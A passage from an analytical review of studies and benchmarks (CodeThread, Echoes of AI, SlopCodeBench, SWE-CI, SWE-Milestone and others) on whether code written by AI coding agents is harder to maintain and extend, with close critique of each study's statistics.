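Patel and colleagues cite SWE-Shield and *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that quality can suffer even when agents' patches pass their tests. None of this establishes why agents break the rules. They may not know a project's conventions, or may know them but fail to apply them.

### What happens when the rules are explicit

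To test the effect of missing knowledge, Yu and colleagues gave agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.92% to 35.27%. In one revised patch, the agent tried to reuse the project's existing minimum and maximum functions but did not make them the first choice, so the code still used its own version in some cases. All the models except GPT-5 also passed fewer tests after the revisions.

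Agents seem to follow structural rules much more reliably in the web-server study, where the instructions stated the rules from the start. Dente and colleagues found that, among runs that were given structural rules and passed the behavioural tests, at most 0.7% failed a structural check. The instructions mentioned the behavioural tests but not the structural checks, so the agents were not just responding to a warning that their code's structure would be checked.

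The two results conflict less than they appear to. An agent can satisfy the web-server check by creating the right directories and keeping imports pointing downwards, whereas many of the SWE-Shield constraints require it to recognise when a rule applies and which existing code the rule concerns. The low failure rate in the web-server study shows that agents can follow a simple written rule about layout, but the check would not have detected handlers that bypassed the services.

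Following the rules also made it harder for agents to write working code. Every agent in the study built the same service for articles, comments and user profiles, and 291 assertions checked its behaviour. Eight combinations of agent and model passed more than half of these assertions when they were given no structural rules. Their pass rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points when the instructions prescribed the layers, the database and the database library together.

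Dente and colleagues separated the effects by comparing pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement. The layered architecture lowered the share of assertions passed by 9.1 points on average, with a standard error of 1.6. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered it by 19.3 points, so the difficulty of working with a database caused most of the decline.

The effect of the architecture rule also varied between models. GPT-5.2's score fell from 78.2% to 49.3% when the rule was added, while MiniMax M2.5's rose from 88.6% to 92.5% with the same agent software. Each figure comes from only 12 runs, so the average over many pairs is more reliable than either model's result.

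In 20 further tasks, Dente and colleagues removed features from existing layered projects and asked agents to restore them, without telling the agents the design rules. Only GPT-5.2 restored the full behaviour in more than half of its attempts. The grader for these tasks ran only behavioural tests, so the scores do not measure whether the agents followed each project's design.

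## Measuring maintainability by the cost of the next change

Researchers can use metrics and architecture rules to predict how hard code will be to change. They can also have somebody change the code and record the cost, and then they don't have to decide first what good structure looks like. This measures *K*(*P*, *c*), the cost of making change *c* to program *P*, for a few chosen changes.

To compare authors, researchers take two programs that do the same job, *A* written with AI and *H* written by people. They give the same follow-on task to the same kind of successor on each program and calculate

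Δ = *K*(*A*, *c*) − *K*(*H*, *c*).

Because the task and the successor are the same, any difference must come from the earlier code or from chance.

Chance is a bigger problem with human successors. A programmer who has added a feature to one program will add it to the other faster, because she has already solved the problem. Experiments with people therefore need separate groups, and differences in skill within each group make the comparison less precise. An agent can attempt the same task on both programs with no memory of the first attempt, although its results still vary from run to run.

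Time, failures and tokens can all measure how hard the next change is, but each can miss something. Pass rates did not show the extra copies in the `add` task, and a study that times only the people who finish leaves out anyone who gave up because the code was confusing.

### Developers who inherit AI-assisted code

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran this experiment between October 2024 and January 2025 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The participants worked on a Java web application for finding recipes, which had about 2,000 lines of code, deliberate design flaws and one known bug. In the first phase, they fixed the bug and added a filter for total preparation time, producing 39 working programs with AI assistants and 37 without. The most common assistant was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, followed by ChatGPT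 and Cursor.

In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these programs at random and added a filter for cost per serving. None of them was allowed to use AI. The researchers counted only solutions that passed the acceptance tests.

| Second-phase outcome | AI-assisted code | Code written without AI | Effect size | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | δ = −0.08 | 0.56 |
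| Mean Code Health (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | *d* = 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | δ = 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | *d* = −0.21 | 0.37 |

Cliff's δ compares random pairs made up of one member from each group. A value of −0.08 means that, ignoring ties, the developer with AI-assisted code finished sooner in 54% of pairs. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two means, measured in standard deviations. Test coverage is the share of lines of code that the tests run.

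None of the differences is statistically significant, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code might halve the time a successor needs or increase it by a fifth. By a common approximation, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. That is about 128 people in total for a difference of 0.5, which was the researchers' target, and about 800 for a difference of 0.2. With 75 participants, they had a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 and a 17% chance of detecting one of 0.2. Borg and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against large effects, not as evidence of no effect.

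The times were also noisy. About half of all participants took breaks or spread the work over several sessions, and the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Some people spent hours setting up Java. Two thirds of the 225 people assigned to the second phase never submitted a working solution. If poor code made some of them give up, the comparison underestimates how much harder poor code is to change.

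In a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a prior assumption about the effect, developers who inherited code from habitual AI users finished an estimated 12.6% faster, with a 95% interval from 46% faster to 33% slower. The probability of any speedup was 76%, but it fell to about 38% under a pessimistic prior assumption, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Code Health rose by an estimated 0.10 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.19. The gain from inheriting an advanced Java programmer's code instead of a beginner's was larger, at 0.16 points. Borg worked for CodeScene by the time of this study.

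The two groups' code did differ in some structural ways. Of the successors who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% of those who inherited unassisted code. AI users had tended to write fewer separate methods, so their successors often added a new filter as another branch in an existing method. Successors who inherited unassisted code more often passed bare numbers and strings between methods (26% compared with 8%), which CodeScene also counts as a smell.

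In the first phase, AI users' median completion time was 30.7% shorter. For habitual users, the paper reports an estimated speedup of 55.9% in its abstract and 59.6% in its discussion. The researchers did not assign these groups randomly. They put people who preferred AI into the AI group, which contained more Java beginners. This also limits the second phase, because only the successors were randomly assigned, and the researchers had to adjust statistically for the original authors' Java skill.

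A per-file quality score can also fail to reflect how much code was added. The median AI user added 123 lines, compared with 166 for the median participant without AI, but four AI users added more than 2,000, while nobody without AI added more than 660. One program grew by 10,788 lines, roughly 90% of them comments, test code and a styling library, and still had the second-highest Code Health of the first phase.

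### Agents that inherit agents' code

Patel and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which agents both write the code and make the next change to it. Their framework, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two. The researchers start from a real project as it was before its developers fixed an issue. They delete the bodies of the functions to be edited, keep the signatures, and ask an agent to restore the missing code from a written description. They accept the restored code only if it passes the tests that the original code passed and still fails the tests for the issue. If it passed the issue's tests, the agent would already have done the second task. The same model then tries to resolve the issue twice, once on the restored code and once on the original human code.

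The study used 1,377 tasks from 78 projects. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5, all with the same agent software. Each model's restored code failed the acceptance check on some tasks, so the main comparison covers the 406 tasks where all four models' code passed. The table gives the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when a model built on its own earlier code instead of human-written code. The last row combines the tasks behind the published percentages.

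| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All shared tasks (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Twelve of the sixteen comparisons favour human code, but many of the differences amount to very few tasks. On SWE-bench Multilingual, 3.1 points equals one task. On FeatBench, GPT-5's fall of 12.5 points represents two tasks and Claude's gain represents one. The largest fall, GLM's 13.1 points on SWE-bench Pro, is more substantial because it represents 34 tasks. GPT-5 resolved 187 of the 406 shared tasks on each kind of code, so the overall effect comes from the other three models. The average fall was largest for refactoring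 tasks (8.2 points), which reorganise existing code, and smallest for bug fixes (4.1 points).

Patel and colleagues ran each model only once per task and version. An agent can pass a task once and fail it once on identical code, so chance alone would produce some split outcomes, but these should favour human code and agent code equally often. Across all the tasks available for each model, there were 454 split outcomes, and the model succeeded on the human code in 64.3% of them.

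If the 454 split outcomes were independent, this share would be about six standard errors from an even split. They are not fully independent, because the same task can appear once for each model. But even if the effective sample size were only a quarter of 454, the share would still be about three standard errors from even. Random variation between runs therefore does not easily explain the overall pattern, though the individual cells of the table are unreliable because they rely on single runs.

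Two features of the design could favour human code for reasons unrelated to maintainability. The project's developers wrote the fix and its tests for the human version, so the tests may rely on details of that version. The human code was also public, and a model that saw it in training may extend it more easily. But the experiment also leaves out many design faults that could make agents' code harder to change. The agents filled in an average of 3.5 functions per task within an architecture designed by people, so the results do not show how well agents can build on an architecture of their own.

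### Differences in error handling

Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 405 of the split outcomes to find out what separated the two versions. The regression estimates how each feature of a task changes the odds that the human code was the successful version. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double, for example from 3:2 to 3:1. The features included four static metrics, two for complexity and two for size, measured after each step.

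| Feature | Odds ratio for human code succeeding | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity of the restored code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Cognitive complexity of the restored code | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Halstead volume of the restored code | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Executable lines in the restored code | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Restored code changed input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
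| Extra lines after the second task | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Easier task | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

The first four rows compare the agent's code with the human code it replaced. None of these metrics helped predict which version would succeed, but a change in how the code handled bad input or errors did. The researchers used a language model to look for such changes and checked 50 of its labels by hand. A second model acting as judge gave a similar odds ratio of 1.70.

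Suppose, for example, that the online shop's original fee function raises an error if a parcel has no weight, while an agent's version returns an empty value. All the existing tests supply a weight, so both versions pass. The next task is to add insurance, and its tests include an order without a weight, which the program should reject. The successor adds insurance correctly in both cases, but the missing-weight test fails on the agent's version because the fee function raises no error.

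The two versions in this example behaved differently from the start, and a thirteenth or fourteenth test could have exposed the difference before the second task began. The fall in resolve rates therefore reflects both gaps in the tests and code that is harder to change, as did the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments in METR's review. A silent change in error handling still adds work to the next task, because somebody has to find it. But a project can deal with it by writing more tests, which would not help with four copies of a pricing rule.

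The regression is also weaker evidence than its odds ratios suggest. After a strict correction for testing twelve features, task difficulty (*p* = 0.003) remains significant, but error handling (*p* = 0.011) does not. The regression as a whole explains little of the variation. The judge directly linked the failing test to the changed validation or error handling in only 20.6% of the cases it examined.

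### How both results can hold

The two experiments do not contradict each other statistically. The interval in *Echoes of AI* includes a slowdown of a fifth, so that study could not rule out a moderate harm like the one Patel and colleagues found. The experiments also measured different outcomes, since Borg and colleagues recorded how long successful developers took and Patel and colleagues recorded how often agents succeeded. If AI-written code made a tenth of successors fail without delaying the rest, only Patel and colleagues' method would detect it.

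*Echoes of AI* and CodeThread produced their code in different ways. Most participants in *Echoes of AI* used assistants that completed lines or answered questions, and the researchers observed nobody handing the entire task to an autonomous agent. A programmer working this way can reject a strange default value or ask for a clearer version. In CodeThread, once an agent's code had passed the tests, it went to the next agent without anybody reading it.

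Human and agent successors may also struggle with different things. A developer who notices that a function returns an empty value might check what the rest of the program expects, while an agent might build on the function as it is. Neither study tested this. Borg and colleagues did not let successors use AI, and Patel and colleagues left out human successors because including them would have meant recruiting many developers. A team whose programmers maintain the output of autonomous agents therefore cannot apply either result directly.

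The recipe application was small enough for a newcomer to understand in an afternoon, and Borg and colleagues say that studying architectural questions requires larger systems. Patel and colleagues found the largest single fall in results on SWE-bench Pro, where successors' changes covered 5.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified. This is consistent with inherited faults mattering more when a change affects many parts of a program, but the pattern did not hold for every model. MiniMax's results fell by about the same amount on both benchmarks.

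### Does messy code slow agents down?

If agents take over maintenance, code has to be easy for them to change, and they may not need what people need. An agent can read a thousand lines in seconds and does not get bored making four similar edits. But Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, reported in 2025 that AI tools seemed to work better on well-divided code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by varying the quality of the code instead of its author.

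The researchers selected 5,000 Python programs written by people for programming competitions, each with 60 to 120 lines and at least one code smell. Half had a Code Health of 9 or more, which the researchers counted as healthy, and half scored lower. They asked models to refactor each program for maintainability without changing what it did, then ran the competition's tests. Because of the cost, they used only 1,000 of the programs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, an agent running the same model.

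| Model or agent | Broke the tests, healthy code | Broke the tests, unhealthy code | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
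| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

All five medium-sized models broke healthy code 15% to 31% less often than messy code. The differences for the two Anthropic systems were not statistically significant, but their relative risks fall in the same range, and their confidence intervals are wide because they had fewer programs and fewer failures. The results therefore do not show that stronger models handle messy code as well as healthy code. The difference for Claude Code was only 1.4 percentage points, so even if it is real, it would matter much less than the choice of model.

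Claude Code also had fewer opportunities to break things because it mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout. Code Health stayed the same in more than 60% of the programs that still passed their tests. The researchers did not let it run commands, so it could not run the tests and repair its mistakes, as it can in ordinary use.

As in *Code Red*, the difficulty of the problem may confound the result, because hard problems can lead to both tangled code and mistakes. Unhealthy programs also gave the models more to improve, and larger edits carry more risk. Code Health was the most useful of three predictors, ahead of program length and how hard the text was for the model to predict. But simple decision trees using all three predicted which refactorings would fail barely better than chance, ranking a failure above a success in 54% to 57% of random pairs.

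CodeScene, Borg and Tornhill's employer, makes a stronger claim about cost in *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage*, where it reports that agents use up to 50% more tokens on unhealthy code. It bases this claim on writing tests and refactoring in Python, Java and C++. The 50% figure is the worst case, so the typical increase could be far lower. Token counts would still be a useful addition to these experiments, since bad structure might make a strong agent search longer rather than fail tests.

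### The case for disposable code

Some programmers argue that the structure of source code will stop mattering because agents can replace it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, a blog post, describes a vision of "dark software factories" where nobody inspects source code, much as few programmers now inspect the machine instructions a compiler produces. On this view, people would keep a description of what the program should do and generate new code whenever that description changes.

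The argument has a simple economic form. Suppose an agent can write and check a complete replacement at cost *R*. No change then needs to cost more than *R*, and the expected change cost becomes

*M*(*P*) = Σ p(*c*) · min(*K*(*P*, *c*), *R*).

A change might take one hour in a well-structured program and six hours in a badly structured one. If a rewrite takes 100 hours, good structure saves five hours. If a rewrite takes two hours, good structure saves only one, because rewriting the badly structured program is faster than changing it. Once a rewrite takes less than an hour, good structure saves nothing on this change.

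A 2026 rewrite of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit that runs programs, installs packages and runs tests, gives some idea of how far *R* has fallen. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, largely with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes the model, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

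The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner split the work among four copies of the project, with 16 agents working on each. The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and two adversarial reviews checked each set of changes. None of the translated code compiled at first, and agents spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors. The port took 11 days, most of which Sumner spent monitoring the agents, reading their outputs and adjusting their instructions.

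The resulting pull request added more than a million lines, too many for anyone to review in the usual way. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner's explanation of how he gained confidence in it, which begins with a test suite of a million assertions. The suite did not depend on the programming language, so it could check both the old and new versions. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version in its Claude Code tool on 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) later found evidence that his own copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version.

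The port shows that a team with very good tests can replace half a million lines of code within two weeks. It is weaker evidence that structure no longer matters, because the agents were translating a design that came from years of human work. Sumner decided to merge the port partly because the new code matched the original so closely. To generate a program of that size from a written description, the agents would also have to choose an architecture. Early users noticed no problems, which is encouraging, but Claude Code is only one of the programs that run on Bun.

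### What a rewrite preserves

A rewrite is certain to preserve only the behaviour that something checks. None of the shop's twelve tests covers a 4.5 kg parcel, so a new program could charge any fee for one and still pass. Careful agents will usually preserve more than the tests require, but small risks add up. Suppose customers rely on 1,000 details of a program and the tests check 950 of them. If each of the other 50 has a 90% chance of surviving a rewrite, five will change on average, and the chance that all 50 survive is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. A team that rewrites the program for every new feature takes this risk each time.

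Ordinary edits can also break behaviour that no test checks, but they usually leave most of the program unchanged. The first step of CodeThread is a small rewrite in which agents replace a few deleted functions from a description and the existing tests check the result. Some replacements passed those tests but handled errors differently, and in most of the cases examined the difference remained after the next task. The Bun port had nearly two assertions for every line of Zig, as well as the original source for comparison. A project with sparse tests has much less protection, and discarding the old source also removes the only complete record of what the program did.

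People read source code for reasons other than changing it, and *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* mentions debugging and audits for legal compliance. An auditor who must establish that a program never stores card numbers cannot rely on a sample of runs. A complete rewrite of the program could also make last year's audit useless.

A less drastic plan is to accept untidy code now and have agents refactor it when it becomes a problem. *CodeTaste*, a benchmark of 100 large refactorings from 87 projects, suggests agents would need guidance. The refactorings changed about 92 files on average. When GPT-5.2 received only a general area to improve, its changes matched the human refactoring 7.9% of the time by the benchmark's measure, and a separate planning stage raised this to 15.1%. A low match does not prove a refactoring is bad, because a codebase can have several faults worth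 fixing. But in one case, an agent that was supposed to improve a project's organisation and naming only corrected spelling mistakes in class names.

Disposable code would also make it more important to maintain the tests and specification. If forty tests contain the fee for a 4.5 kg parcel as a fixed number, somebody has to update all forty when the carrier moves its limit to 4 kg. An agent can make the edits, but it must distinguish tests that should change from tests that have found a mistake. A suite that takes its expected fees from one shared table would need only one edit, for the same reason the shop's table-based program does.

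## What happens when agents keep extending their own code

A follow-on task measures how much work a single change takes. Several benchmarks now have agents make a long series of changes to one program to test whether it decays as Lehman and Parnas described.

### How SlopCodeBench works

SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty directory. At each later checkpoint, it gets a specification for new features and the directory as it left it. It has no record of its earlier conversations, so it has to work out its past decisions from the code.

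The specifications describe only what a user could observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints. They don't prescribe files, classes or functions, so the agent has to choose an architecture and keep building on it. The agent never sees the hidden tests or their results, because these could contain hints about the design. Orlanski and colleagues wrote the problems by hand and discarded any that leading agents could solve in one attempt or that didn't test design decisions.

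One problem asks for a tool that searches source code, in five checkpoints:

1. Find exact text and text patterns in Python files.
2. Support JavaScript and C++ as well.
3. Match code by its structure, with placeholders that can stand for any expression.
4. Add rules that select parts of the code's structure, and fix matches automatically.
5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

Suppose an agent writes a separate search function for each language. To support three more languages at the last checkpoint, it has to write three more functions, each handling four kinds of rule. If it had put the details of each language behind a common interface at the start, it could add three parsers and leave the search code unchanged. Both designs pass the tests at the first checkpoint, when Python is the only language.

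### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues noticed that agents tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of dividing it among several. They measure this with structural erosion. Each function *f* has a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity (*CC*) and its number of source lines (*SLOC*):

mass(*f*) = *CC*(*f*) × √*SLOC*(*f*).

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with three functions:

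| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search` | 12 | 36 | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| `load` | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| `report` | 3 | 16 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

Only `search` exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 72/100 = 0.72. If a programmer splits `search` into three functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 5, the mass of each is 20. No function now has a complexity above 10, so erosion falls to 0.

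Erosion would fall just as far if the cuts were arbitrary and made the code harder to follow. The Maintainability Index has the same weakness. Erosion can also rise when code improves. If `load` and `report` are unused and the programmer deletes them, erosion rises from 0.72 to 1.

The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or wasteful. To find wasteful lines, the researchers wrote 137 rules for patterns such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both duplicated and wasteful counts once. If a 1,000-line program has 250 duplicated lines and 120 wasteful ones, and 50 lines are both, its verbosity is (250 + 120 − 50)/1,000 = 0.32.

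### Fifteen models on 196 checkpoints

The 15 models tested all wrote Python and were told only to implement the specification fully. The table gives the share of checkpoints that each of six models passed under three standards, and the average quality of its code.

| Model | Passed all tests, old and new | Passed all new tests | Passed core tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
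| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

The best result under the strictest standard was 29 of the 196 checkpoints, or 14.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. But this standard is a weak measure of structure, because old tests carry forward and one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. The strongest models passed the core tests, which check behaviour stated in the specification, at about two thirds of checkpoints.

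The average pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Poor code structure could explain the drop, but so could harder tasks, since matching code by its structure in six languages is more difficult than finding text in one. The benchmark never has an agent start a late checkpoint from well-designed code, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

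Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 to 23.7. Some of that growth is natural as a program gains features, but erosion and verbosity are proportions, so they do not rise just because a program gets longer. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication. The proportion of duplicated code rose by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3%.

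Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called `forge` shows how this happens. At the first checkpoint, its `main` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard Python library to read command-line options. By the eighth, `main` had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two almost identical branches for each of seven options, one for the form `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`. A short helper function could have handled all seven options.

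### Does erosion make the next checkpoint harder?

The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2 times from the first to the last, although agents changed a smaller proportion of the code at late checkpoints. A longer program takes more tokens to read even if it is well designed, so technical debt may not explain the whole increase.

The researchers calculated how well each measure predicts the results of the next checkpoint:

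| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relation to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint. Changing the complexity threshold and the weight given to length did little to strengthen the relation, and the best of nine versions reached −0.136. The number of lines predicted both outcomes better, as file size did in the four Java systems that Sjøberg and colleagues studied.

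These correlations do not prove that erosion is harmless, because they combine problems of very different difficulty and measure only its effect on agents at the next checkpoint. A person fixing one option in the 240-line `main` function might struggle where an agent does not. Still, rising erosion alone is not enough evidence that agents' code is becoming harder to extend.

### The comparison with human projects

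Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub to find out whether these levels are unusual. The projects' latest versions averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for agents' code. Only 18 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Hugging Face's Transformers library, whose developers deliberately keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

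The comparison is between maintained projects and new programs. People tend to abandon code they cannot maintain, so the projects that remain may be better than a typical first attempt. Popularity does not seem to matter, since projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars scored about the same as those with more than 10,000. But even the least popular were projects that people had chosen to keep working on.

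A project's size also affects its erosion score. In the program with three functions, `search` alone produced an erosion of 0.72. In a project with another 100 functions like `load` and `report`, the same function would produce an erosion of about 0.05. One complicated function can therefore give a small command-line tool a high score but barely change the score of a large library. The rules for wasteful code might also favour code written by people, because the researchers based them partly on patterns they had observed in agents' code.

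The agents' code also seemed to decline faster. Its erosion rose by 0.0264 per checkpoint, about five times the human projects' rate of 0.0053 per sampled commit (a saved set of changes). These rates are hard to compare because each checkpoint adds a substantial feature, while the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each project's history, so consecutive samples could be days or years apart. Comparing how often each measure rose somewhat reduces this problem. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of human projects, but the gap for verbosity was smaller, at 75.5% and 68%.

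The agents' prompt also asked only for a program that met the specification, adding, "That is all you need to do." Many open-source contributors, by contrast, have to satisfy a reviewer who cares about structure. A fairer test would give programmers the same 36 problems, one checkpoint at a time, with the same instruction. The data show that unreviewed agent code scores much worse than maintained human projects, but people working under the same conditions might also have scored worse.

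### Asking for better code

The researchers also tried asking agents for better code quality, using two prompts. In the "anti-slop" prompt, they told agents to avoid very large functions, deep nesting, unnecessary checks and variables used only once. In the "plan-first" prompt, they told agents to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor.

| Model | Prompt | Passed all tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
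|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
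| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models, and the anti-slop prompt brought GPT 5.5's erosion below the human average. But the prompts reduced the starting levels more than they slowed the decline in quality, which still averaged about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Quality improved from start to finish only for GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt. The anti-slop prompt names several of the patterns that the two measures detect, so lower scores do not necessarily mean the code is easier to change.

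Across seven comparisons, the strict pass rate fell in five, stayed the same in one, and rose in one. The rise, for MiniMax M2.7 with the anti-slop prompt, was 0.6 points, or one checkpoint. The largest falls, both for GPT 5.5, were 11 and 13 checkpoints. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) put SlopCodeBench's margin of error at 15.5 percentage points. That figure appears to assume a pass rate near 50%. At a pass rate of 14.8%, the same calculation gives about 11 points. Comparing two prompts on the same problems is more precise than these margins suggest, but the smaller differences between prompts, and most of the ranking of models, could be due to chance.

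### Judging code by later test results

The main score in the benchmark *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is based on the assumption that an agent whose earlier changes were well designed will pass more tests later. It includes no structural measure. Each of the 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real Python project and has a newer version as its target, on average 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent, the architect, studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and another, the programmer, implements them. They repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

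Let *n*(*c*) be the number of tests that code *c* passes, with *c*₀ the old version and *c*\* the newer one. If the agents have improved on the old version or matched it, the score for a round is

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) / (*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)).

If they have made it worse, the denominator is *n*(*c*₀), so breaking every working test gives −1. EvoScore is a weighted average over the *N* rounds:

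*e* = Σ γⁱ *a*(*c*ᵢ) / Σ γⁱ, with γ ≥ 1.

A larger γ gives later rounds more weight. Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the newer one passes 100. Over three rounds, one pair of agents passes 95, 95 and 90 tests, and another passes 85, 90 and 96. With γ = 1, the first pair leads 0.67 to 0.52. With γ = 2, the second leads 0.64 to 0.61, because the first pair broke five tests in the last round.

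The first pair may have written code that was hard to change, or just made a mistake in the third round. EvoScore does not distinguish between these cases, so it measures an agent's skill at long tasks as well as the quality of its code. Chen and colleagues also note that agents meet the easy requirements first, which by itself would slow progress later.

Most of the 20 models tested completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without ever breaking a test that had been passing, and only two, both Claude Opus models, completed more than half. However, the instructions forbade the programmer to run tests, so an agent in ordinary use could catch some of these mistakes before submitting its work.

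Chen and colleagues compared the structure of models' successful solutions with that of human code. Fifteen of the 20 models scored better than people on Pylint, a tool that checks coding conventions, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index. The models also changed fewer lines. The lower index scores and smaller changes would fit the pattern seen in SlopCodeBench, where agents add branches to existing functions, although the index is a weak guide to how hard code is to change.

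### Continuous work and isolated tasks

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, divides the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of commits that together add one piece of functionality. In the continuous setting, agents work through a project's milestones on their own accumulated code. In the independent setting, they start each milestone from the code that the project's developers had written by then. SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI lack this comparison.

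Scores exceeded 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was Claude Opus 4.6's 38.03%. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. Both settings use the same milestones, so harder tasks cannot explain the fall.

The score exaggerates how badly the programs work, though. It is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

recall = tests fixed / tests that needed fixing

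precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1).

An average milestone has about 17 tests for new behaviour and 6,218 for existing behaviour. If an agent passes all 17 new tests but breaks 62 (1%) of the old ones, its recall is 1 and its precision is 18/80 = 0.225. Its score is then 2 × 0.225 / 1.225 ≈ 0.37, close to the best result in the benchmark. A program that scores 38% may therefore do nearly everything it should.

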